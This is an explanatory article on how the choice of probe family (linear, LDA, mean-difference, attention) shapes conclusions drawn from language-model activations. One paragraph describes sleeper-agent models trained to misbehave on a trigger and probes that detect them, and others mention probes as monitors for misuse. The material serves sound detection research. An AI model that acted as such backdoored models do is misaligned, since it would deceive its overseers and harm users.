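# How the choice of probe family biases conclusions about what a model knows

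## What a probe measures and what is inferred from it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. If the predictions hold up on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the method's first period of popularity between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the grammatical information in language models. Researchers have since applied probes to truth, deception and misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to the use of probes on live Gemini traffic to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

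The predictions depend on both the network and the probe. A probe that can draw only a flat boundary between two classes will fail on a property whose examples sit in the middle of all the others, even if the network separates them clearly. A more flexible probe may succeed there, but on other properties it may succeed for reasons that don't show what the network knows. So two groups that use different probes on the same network and labelled data can reach opposite conclusions about what the network knows.

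### Activations, labels and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has its own vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called its activation. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how to build a probe. Researchers collect labeled texts, run them through the model, store the activations from one layer, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. They then score the classifier on held-out examples that weren't used in training. This last step is essential because a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can generally fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

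The commonest kind is the linear probe. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability of "yes". The activations with $s(x)=0$ form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the vector $w$ points straight across it. People who speak of a model's "truth direction" usually mean a vector of this sort.

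A probe's scores become decisions once a threshold is set. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above it. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A probe can have an AUROC of 1 but an accuracy of only 50% because the threshold is in the wrong place.

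For a monitor, the false-positive rate often matters most. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, therefore report both AUROC and recall, the share of positives caught, at a 1% false-positive rate. Which training recipe looks better can depend on the metric. When they trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails plus many ordinary ones, instead of equal numbers of each, and then tested on text messages, average AUROC rose by 0.012 while recall fell by 0.031, though both changes are small.

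### Six claims, and what each one needs

The weakest conclusion a probe's score can support is that the activations contain information about the label, meaning that someone who had the activations could guess the label better than someone who did not. A held-out score reliably better than the base rate is enough to support this conclusion. (If 90% of examples are negative, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time.) But we learn almost nothing about the model from this. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that as long as no two sentences share the same activations, the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does, so the raw text would pass the same test. The information may also be about something correlated with the label. Barez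 and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech.

People usually care whether the information is in a convenient form. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of permitted predictors, as the largest reduction in uncertainty that any predictor in the set can achieve. If the set consists of linear predictors, this definition gives an exact meaning to the second claim, that a property is linearly readable. A linear probe's good score on held-out data directly supports that claim for similar data.

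Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give another reason to care about linear readability in particular. They prove that, under mild conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a mixture of rotating, stretching and shifting). Linear probes remain linear under any such map, so whether a property is linearly readable does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

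A linear probe has exactly one vector $w$ however many directions would work, so its success doesn't show that the property lies along only one direction. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction built from yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that they remain separate along many directions. To show that there is only one, a researcher has to remove the direction from the activations, train a fresh probe on what remains, and see it fail. The direction should also carry over from one subject to another. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards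 for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this uniformity. They point to weak evidence that truth lacks it, because the best direction for plain statements about cities differs from the best direction for negated ones.

The claim that a property sits in a few neurons, meaning a few entries of the activation, requires a probe restricted to those entries that does about as well as the full probe and better than probes on other small sets of entries. Even then, the claim is about a particular set of axes. For example, a feature equal to $x_1 + x_2$ occupies a single entry if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, other rotations spread it over all the entries. The feature is still a single direction after any of these rotations, but the list of neurons it occupies may no longer be short. Lee and Kondor prove that a change of coordinates does not in general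 preserve sparsity.

The claim that the model uses the property is causal, so testing it requires changing the activation and observing the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available and used information as well established. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the gap with a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, although nobody uses that information to navigate. Some applications do not need this causal evidence. An alarm for cyberattack requests works if harmful requests can be detected from the model's activations on traffic like today's, whether or not the model uses that information.

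The claim that a probe reads out a model's beliefs is the hardest to support. Herrmann and Levinstein require the readout to be accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it produces text. Accuracy alone has misled people. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes that scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned a feature that matches truth in sentences without "not". Other properties that correlate with truth, such as being "true and easy to verify online", are harder to rule out.

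### Why a low score proves so little

High scores need interpretation, but they do establish something. It is harder to draw conclusions from low scores, for a reason that comes from information theory.

Let $Y$ be the label and $X$ the activation. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation; for a yes/no label with equal numbers of each it is 1 bit. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of the label given the activation, and $q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the probe assigns. The uncertainty that remains after looking is

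$$H(Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(Y\mid X)\right],$$

and the information about the label in the activations is the difference, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has $p$. What a researcher can measure is the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data, which estimates

$$C(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\right].$$

Since $-\log_2 q = -\log_2 p + \log_2 (p/q)$, taking averages gives

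$$C(q) = H(Y\mid X) + D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Substituting into the definition of information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - C(q) + D \;\geq\; H(Y) - C(q).$$

Pimentel and colleagues derive this bound. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange it as $C(q) = H(Y) - I(X;Y) + D$. The measured value $C(q)$ therefore depends on both the activations, through $I(X;Y)$, and the probe, through $D$.

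With a balanced yes/no label, a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.6 bits about the label. A cross-entropy of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, so the true figure could be anything from zero to the full bit. For example, if one entry of the activation is 0 for every "yes" example, and is $-1$ for half the "no" examples and $+1$ for the other half, that entry completely determines the label. But no weighted sum puts 0 on one side of a threshold and both $-1$ and $+1$ on the other, and the best a logistic probe can do is assign 50% to every example, which gives a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit. A probe that can square the entry gets every example right.

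Overconfidence can also make a probe understate the information it has extracted. If a probe is right on 90% of held-out examples but always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer, its rare errors raise the cross-entropy to about 1.0 bit, and the lower bound on information is close to zero. Reducing the stated probability to 90% changes neither the model nor the probe's decisions, but it lowers the cross-entropy to 0.47 bits and raises the bound to 0.53 bits.

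The shortfall $D$ thus has two parts. The first is the distance between the truth and the best member of the probe family. Xu and colleagues show that enlarging the family cannot increase this part. The second is the distance between that best member and the probe obtained by training on a limited number of examples, which often grows with the family. This is partly why researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. The bound also holds only for the expected cross-entropy on fresh data. A small test set gives a noisy estimate of it, and on training data a probe that has memorised the labels can make information appear to be present when it is not.

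In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of four answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give, using activations from partway through its written reasoning. Linear probes did little better than guessing at every layer and every point in the reasoning. On questions that mainly call for recall, attention probes, which pool many tokens and learn how heavily to weight each one, predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the model had not yet settled on an answer. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the boundary's shape, because the attention probes also read more tokens. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the activation at a single token often does not contain the answer.

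Barez and colleagues say that inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy is an inappropriate use of probing. They are right when the evidence comes from a single probe. If probes from many different families fail on the same activations with plenty of data, the more likely explanation is that the information is absent, though this is still not proven.

### The main families

*Conditional probing* (2021) defines a probe family as a set of functions from activations to label probabilities. The rule for choosing a function from that set also matters. Mean difference, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and logistic regression all produce a weighted sum and a flat boundary, but they can pick different weights from the same data. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) lets each class have its own spread, and a multilayer perceptron is a small neural network.

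In the table, $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. The counts cover parameters estimated from the data, excluding class frequencies and any separately tuned threshold. The LDA count is far larger than the $d+1$ numbers in the finished probe because the shared covariance has an entry for every pair of activation entries. The polynomial count follows Lee and Kondor. The perceptron has one hidden layer of $m$ units, with $m=100$ in the last column. The attention probe has a single head, with one vector to weight the tokens and one to score them.

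| Probe | Assumption | Boundary | Numbers to estimate | At $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Class averages suffice; ideal if spread is equal in all directions | Flat | $2d$ | 8,192 |
| LDA | Gaussian classes with one shared covariance | Flat | $2d + d(d+1)/2$ | 8.4 million |
| Logistic regression | Log-odds of the label are a weighted sum | Flat | $d+1$ | 4,097 |
| QDA | Gaussian classes, each with its own covariance | Quadratic curve | $d^2+3d$ | 16.8 million |
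| Polynomial, degree $\ell$ | Log-odds are a polynomial of the entries | Curved, up to degree $\ell$ | $\binom{d+\ell}{\ell}$ | 8.4 million for $\ell=2$ |
| Multilayer perceptron | A small network can compute the log-odds | Flat pieces joined at angles (with ReLU units) | $m(d+2)+1$ | about 410,000 |
| Attention-based | A few tokens carry the signal | Flat for one token, curved across several | $2d$ | 8,192 |

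## Modelling the activations or modelling the label: two ways to fit a linear probe

LDA and logistic regression both draw a flat boundary, but LDA has to estimate far more parameters because it first builds a statistical model of the activations in each class, then uses that model to predict the label. Logistic regression predicts the label directly from the activations. The two methods can give different results on the same data, sometimes very different ones.

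### From Gaussian classes to a weighted sum

Suppose the activations in class $k$ (0 or 1) follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in class $k$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are

$$\ln\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \tfrac12(x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) + \tfrac12(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0).$$

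The normalising constants of the two Gaussians have already cancelled, because they depend only on $\Sigma$. Multiplying out the brackets produces the term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ twice with opposite signs, so it cancels too, and nothing quadratic in $x$ survives. What remains is $w^\top x + b$, with

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0), \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \tfrac12\left(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right).$$

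LDA plugs estimates of the means, the covariance and the class shares into these formulas. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class already differ a lot. If two uncorrelated entries have the same gap between class means, but one has four times the variance, it gets a quarter of the weight. With equal class shares, the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means. (If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the boundary would curve.)

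Logistic regression assumes only the last line of the derivation, that the log-odds equal $w^\top x+b$, and nothing about how the activations are distributed. It picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy on the training labels. Ting (2026) points out in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give linear log-odds, but so do some other distributions. One example is activations whose entries are independent yes/no values within each class.

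Both methods can produce any flat boundary. LDA would give the same $w$ as logistic regression if the classes were Gaussian with the identity matrix as $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $w$. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a Discriminative Classifier*, go further and argue that "generative" and "discriminative" describe how people use a model more than what the model is. So when LDA fails on some activations and logistic regression succeeds, LDA could have represented the same boundary, and it failed because of how it was fitted.

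### What logistic regression loses when the Gaussian model is right

If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, LDA uses the data more efficiently than logistic regression. Efron (1975) quantified this advantage by comparing the two methods' excess error, which is the gap between a trained probe's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. He defined efficiency as LDA's average excess error divided by logistic regression's, in the limit of many examples. Both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so an efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do as well as LDA.

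The efficiency depends on how far apart the classes are, usually measured by $\Delta = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}$, the distance between the means in units of within-class standard deviation. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint Efron's values for two equally common classes. The last column is the reciprocal of the efficiency.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to LDA |
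|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 22.7% | 0.968 | 1.03 |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.786 | 1.27 |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.486 | 2.06 |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

The efficiency loss grows with separation because logistic regression relies mostly on examples near the boundary, and there are few of these when the classes are far apart. LDA uses all the examples to estimate the means and the covariance. Class imbalance increases the loss somewhat. At $\Delta=3$ in many dimensions, the efficiency falls from 0.641 to 0.511 when 90% of the examples belong to one class.

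These ratios correspond to small differences in error rate. At $\Delta=3$, Lee and Wang's formula puts LDA's excess error at about $0.14\,d/n$ and logistic regression's at about $0.22\,d/n$. With 5 dimensions and 100 examples, the error rates are 7.4% and 7.8%. McLachlan and Byth (1979) also found that logistic regression's expected error rate is only a little higher than LDA's, even for well-separated classes. The comparison assumes clean data, and Michalek and Tripathi (1980) showed that wrong labels and measurement error both improve logistic regression's performance relative to LDA.

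### Naive Bayes and the logarithmic rate

People sometimes cite a much stronger result in favour of generative probes, which is that they need exponentially fewer examples. The result comes from Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), which compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the entries of $x$ as independent within each class. The Gaussian version they studied is LDA with a diagonal covariance matrix, so it has $d$ variances to estimate and no covariances.

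The proof begins with how accurately one can estimate many averages at once. If an entry always lies between 0 and 1, the chance that its average over $m$ examples is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2m}$. For $d$ entries, the chance that any of the averages is off by that much is at most $2d\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

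With $d=4{,}096$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 600 examples. Doubling the dimension adds only 35.

Accurate averages don't guarantee accurate decisions, because the score is a sum of $d$ terms whose small errors can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that the scores lie far from the threshold relative to the accumulated error. This holds, for instance, if a fixed fraction of the entries carries information about the label and the entries are not too strongly dependent. Under such conditions, naive Bayes gets close to its limiting error rate after a number of examples proportional to $\log d$, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to $d$. But the limiting error of logistic regression is at least as low as that of naive Bayes. (Ng and Jordan's proof treats logistic regression as directly minimising the number of training errors.) They therefore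 expected naive Bayes to do better on small training sets and logistic regression to match and usually beat it on larger ones, which is roughly what happened on most of their 15 datasets.

None of this applies to LDA with a full covariance matrix. Ng and Jordan acknowledge that the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse until the number of examples is at least proportional to $d$, so full LDA cannot learn much faster than logistic regression.

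Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, tested diagonal and full LDA separately. On eight real datasets with continuous features, full LDA was worse than diagonal LDA with few training examples and better with many. On simulated Gaussian data, the version of LDA whose assumptions held was best at every sample size. On log-normal data, which are skewed and heavy-tailed, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing sign that LDA converged faster. They concluded that the predicted crossover is unreliable. The original curves do seem to replicate, though. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, reran six of Ng and Jordan's datasets and got curves of the same general shape.

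The experiments closest to probing are in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They extended the theory to any fixed number of classes and replaced the unrealistic assumption about how logistic regression is trained with the logistic loss used in practice. The contrast between $\log d$ and $d$ still held, given some extra assumptions. They then trained both classifiers on features from seven frozen pretrained vision models, using two standard image datasets and growing numbers of examples. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in every setting, but the crossover appeared in only about half of them, mostly with models pretrained on labelled images or on image–text pairs. Naive Bayes can reach its limit quickly and still be the worse choice, because it ignores correlations between entries, which can make that limit poor.

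### A distant cluster

The Gaussian assumption can also fail in a way that more data will not fix. Suppose an activation is one-dimensional and two classes are equally common. Class 0 is centred at $-1$. In class 1, 90% of the examples are centred at $+1$ and 10% at $+21$, perhaps because the latter are statements in an unusual format that the model represents with a much larger activation. Each cluster has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

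The mean of class 1 is $0.9\times1+0.1\times21=3$, so LDA puts its threshold halfway between $-1$ and $3$, at $1$. That is the centre of the main class-1 cluster, so LDA misclassifies half of that cluster and has an overall accuracy of 77.5%. Logistic regression puts the threshold at about 0.01 and has an accuracy of about 98%.

The results differ because the examples at $+21$ influence LDA much more than logistic regression. LDA's direction is the same as the one that ordinary least squares gives when it predicts the labels from the activations, a classical result that Lee and Wang recall. Least squares penalises a prediction for overshooting its target, so a distant example on the correct side still affects the fit. Cross-entropy, as Ting notes, assigns almost no loss to a confident correct prediction. In the example, logistic regression gives the distant cluster log-odds of about 168,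 at which point the cluster has practically no further influence. This insensitivity to distant examples makes logistic regression less efficient in Efron's setting, but here it keeps the cluster from distorting the fit. If the examples at $+21$ were mislabelled, cross-entropy would penalise them heavily and logistic regression would move too.

AUROC would not reveal any of this, because both scores increase with $x$ and so put the examples in the same order. Both probes have an AUROC of about 0.998, and they also look equally good if a researcher tunes the threshold separately. At the default threshold, LDA's accuracy looks mediocre and logistic regression's looks excellent. Cross-entropy shows the largest gap. The distant cluster inflates LDA's variance estimate from 0.25 to 18.25, which pushes its probabilities towards 50%. LDA's cross-entropy is about 0.81 bits, which gives a lower bound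 of 0.19 bits on the information the activations carry about the label. Logistic regression raises that bound to about 0.92 bits.

In more dimensions the direction can also change, which lowers AUROC, and moving the threshold can't correct this. For example, we can add a second entry that is pure noise for the main clusters, and shift the distant tenth of class 1 by 20 along both entries, to $(21, 20)$. The right direction for the main clusters is along the first entry, and logistic regression finds it. The distant points add a lot of within-class variation along the diagonal, so LDA picks a direction nearly perpendicular to it, with weights of about $(4.1, -3.9)$, which is 44 degrees off. The AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.981 in this case, and would fall further if the main clusters overlapped more.

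### More dimensions than examples

Neither Efron's theory nor the worked example quite applies to most probing, where a researcher might have 200 labelled statements and activations with 4,096 entries each.

For LDA, the trouble is the covariance. After subtracting the two class means, 200 examples can vary in at most 198 directions. In the other 3,898 or more, the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a blend such as

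$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\hat\Sigma + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ is a matrix with an easy inverse, such as the diagonal part of $\hat\Sigma$ or a multiple of the identity, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $D$ is the diagonal part, then $\lambda=1$ gives Gaussian naive Bayes.

The amount of shrinkage can matter more than the choice between LDA and other methods. Lee and Wang simulated Gaussian classes with 100 dimensions and 100 training examples, where only one entry differed in mean between the classes and the lowest possible error was 15.9%. With uncorrelated entries, diagonal LDA and shrunken LDA both exceeded that minimum by 8.5 percentage points. When every pair of entries had a correlation of 0.5, diagonal LDA's excess error rose to 24.5 points, for a total error of about 40%, while shrunken LDA's rose only to 9.6. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with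 the widest gap on either side, had an excess error of about 10 points in both cases. Lee and Wang chose the best $\lambda$ for each sample using the true error rate, which is unknown in practice, so the real figures would be somewhat worse.

Their results for penalised logistic regression are odd. Its excess error was 9.5 points when the class difference was spread evenly over all 100 uncorrelated entries, but 15.7 points when the difference was all in one entry. These two set-ups are rotations of each other, and their stated penalty, on the squared length of $w$, is unchanged by rotation, so the errors should have been about the same. The tuning or the software is more likely to have caused the gap than logistic regression itself.

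Logistic regression has a different problem in this regime. With at most $d+1$ examples in general position, $w^\top x_i + b = y_i$ has a solution for any labels $y_i=\pm1$, so a flat boundary can always separate the training data. Infinitely many boundaries do so, and doubling $w$ and $b$ for any of them lowers the cross-entropy, so no finite weights minimise it. For separable datasets, Ng and Jordan therefore averaged the error over randomly sampled separating boundaries.

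Probing software usually adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, which does pick out a single boundary. As the penalty gets weaker, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. A support vector machine with no tolerance for training errors finds the same boundary. To see why, let $R$ be the length of $w$ and $m_i$ the distance of example $i$ from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. The example's loss is $\ln(1+e^{-Rm_i})$, or roughly $e^{-Rm_i}$ when $R$ is large. Weakening the penalty makes $R$ grow, so the example with the smallest distance dominates the total loss. At $R=50$, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 1.2.

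When there are far more dimensions than examples, every training example can be equally close to the maximum-margin boundary. The fit is then the shortest $w$ that satisfies $w^\top x_i+b=y_i$ for every example, which is also the limit of least squares as its penalty goes to zero. LDA's direction is a least-squares direction, so LDA with its covariance shrunk very slightly towards the identity points the same way. In this case, modelling the activations gives the same direction as modelling the label. Under heavy regularisation, both methods approach the difference between the class means, at least when the classes are balanced. Two papers that both report "a logistic regression probe" may have used quite different probes if their penalties differ, so the penalty is an important detail to report.

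### Reading "not encoded" off a small labelled set

How badly can a probe do, for lack of examples, on a property that is plainly there? Suppose the classes are Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, and the means are $\Delta=2$ apart. A flat boundary could then classify 84% of examples correctly. Train on $n$ examples, half from each class, and use the difference between the two class averages as the direction, which is the ideal choice for classes of this shape. The estimated difference is the true one plus noise whose squared length is about $4d/n$. Ignoring the small error in the threshold, the expected accuracy is

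$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+4d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=200$, this gives 59%. On a test set of 100 examples the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a researcher could easily conclude that the property is absent. With 2,000 training examples the accuracy is 72%, and with 20,000 it is 82%.

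Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these numbers are only a guide. But they show that a probe trained on a few hundred labels can score near chance solely because the sample is too small, even if all its assumptions are correct. Training accuracy doesn't help diagnose this, because it would be 100% whether or not the activations encoded the label.

A few quick checks can show whether a probe scored poorly because of how it was fitted. If accuracy is poor but AUROC is high, the threshold is wrong, as with the distant cluster. Training on a quarter, a half and then all of the examples shows whether the score is still rising. If it is, the final score is a poor estimate of what the probe could reach with more data. Trying several penalties, and both LDA with shrinkage and logistic regression, guards against a method that suits the data badly. A researcher can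 also train the same probe, on the same number of examples, to predict a property that is known to be linearly readable and about as subtle. If the probe misses that property too, its failure on the property of interest is very weak evidence that the property is not linearly readable. If it finds the known property easily, and the score on the other stays at chance as the training set grows well past the number of dimensions, it is reasonable to conclude that the property is not linearly readable at that layer, though a probe with a curved boundary might still find it.

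## Mean difference or covariance correction: two directions for one feature

The mean-difference probe uses the gap between the two class averages, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, as its weight vector, while LDA corrects this gap for the within-class covariance and uses $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The two vectors point the same way if the activations within each class spread equally in all directions. Otherwise they usually differ, even with unlimited data and perfectly Gaussian classes, because $\delta$ describes how the activations move when the label changes, while $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the best direction for reading the label off the activations.

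### Truth and a second feature

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explained the difference with a hypothetical model that shifts its activations along a direction $\theta_t$ when a statement is true. The model also represents a second feature, such as the statement's topic, along a direction $\theta_f$. Topic varies independently of truth in the data, but $\theta_f$ is not perpendicular to $\theta_t$.

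The second feature is as common among true statements as among false ones, so averaging over many statements cancels it and $\delta$ points along $\theta_t$. But the second feature also moves individual activations partly along $\theta_t$, which makes the two classes overlap. Tilting a classifier's weight vector away from $\theta_f$ reduces the overlap. Logistic regression does this, so it returns a direction other than $\theta_t$ even though nothing in the data is confounded with truth.

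Marks and Tegmark proposed using the mean difference $\delta$ instead, under the name "mass-mean probe". On centred data, it assigns a statement the probability $\sigma(\delta^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they recommend a corrected form, $\sigma(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$, which is LDA. They did this in their own experiments, so their "mass-mean" accuracies come from LDA when the test statements belong to the training dataset and from the plain mean difference otherwise.

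### When the correlation flips

Suppose that activations have two entries, that the class means differ by $\delta=(2,0)$, and that within each class both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. This fits the picture of truth plus a second feature, because

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}=0.8\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

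The first term is a second feature with variance 0.8 along $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees to the truth direction, and the second term is noise. The inverse is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so LDA's weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ are proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. The mean-difference probe's weights are proportional to $(1,0)$, and the angle between the two vectors is $\arctan 0.8$, or about 39 degrees. LDA gives the second entry a large weight although its average is the same in both classes. That entry mostly measures the second feature, and subtracting 0.8 of it from the first entry removes most of the second feature's influence there.

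The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one is Gaussian, with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$. The chance that it is above zero is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Both probes have $w^\top\delta=2$. The mean-difference probe has a score variance of 1, so its AUROC is $\Phi(1.41)=0.92$. The LDA probe has a score variance of $1+0.64-2(0.8)(0.8)=0.36$, so its AUROC is $\Phi(2.36)=0.99$.

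Now suppose the correlation is $-0.8$ in new data, because a different nuisance feature varies there, one that lies along $(1,-1)$. The mean-difference probe doesn't use the second entry, so its AUROC stays at 0.92. LDA's subtraction now adds to the nuisance instead of canceling it, so its score variance rises to $1+0.64+1.28=2.92$ and its AUROC falls to $\Phi(0.83)=0.80$. The table also includes a partly corrected probe, which adds 1 to both variances before inverting the covariance matrix.

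| Probe | Weights | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $(1,\,0)$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Partly corrected | $(1,\,-0.4)$ | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| LDA | $(1,\,-0.8)$ | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

LDA beats the mean difference as long as the correlation in the new data stays above 0.4. The partly corrected probe is slightly less accurate than LDA on the training distribution, but its accuracy drops less when the correlation changes.

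But covariance correction is sometimes the safer choice. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.8, but true statements score 0.5 higher than false ones on the second feature in the training data, so that $\delta=(2.5,0.5)$, and 0.5 lower in the new data. The mean difference now includes some of the second feature, and its AUROC drops from 0.94 to 0.80. LDA's weights are nearly perpendicular to $(1,1)$, so its AUROC only drops from 0.99 to 0.98. Covariance correction protects against a known nuisance whose relationship with the label changes, but it hurts when the new data contain different nuisances.

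### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before language-model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a pattern, which describes how the measurements change when a signal changes, from a filter, which is the set of weights that best extracts the signal. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. The filter is therefore $(1,-1)$, which weights both sensors equally strongly, but the pattern is $(1,0)$ because only the first sensor picks up the brain signal. A surgeon who used the filter to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

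For linear probes, a researcher can convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the total covariance of the activations, including the variation between classes. In the worked example with equal classes, the total covariance is

$$\Sigma+\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by $(1,-0.8)$ gives $(1.36,0)$, which is the truth direction again. So two papers that publish very different vectors may have found the same feature, and the covariance matrix is enough to check.

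Patterns and filters also behave differently when the axes change. Doubling one entry in every activation vector doubles the pattern's value for that entry and halves the filter's, so the filter's scores stay the same. The mean-difference probe uses a pattern as a filter, so its scores can change. Marks and Tegmark point out that the mean difference becomes LDA if the activations are first rescaled to have equal, uncorrelated spread within each class. The success of a mean-difference probe depends on the choice of axes, even though Lee and Kondor's result implies that linear readability doesn't.

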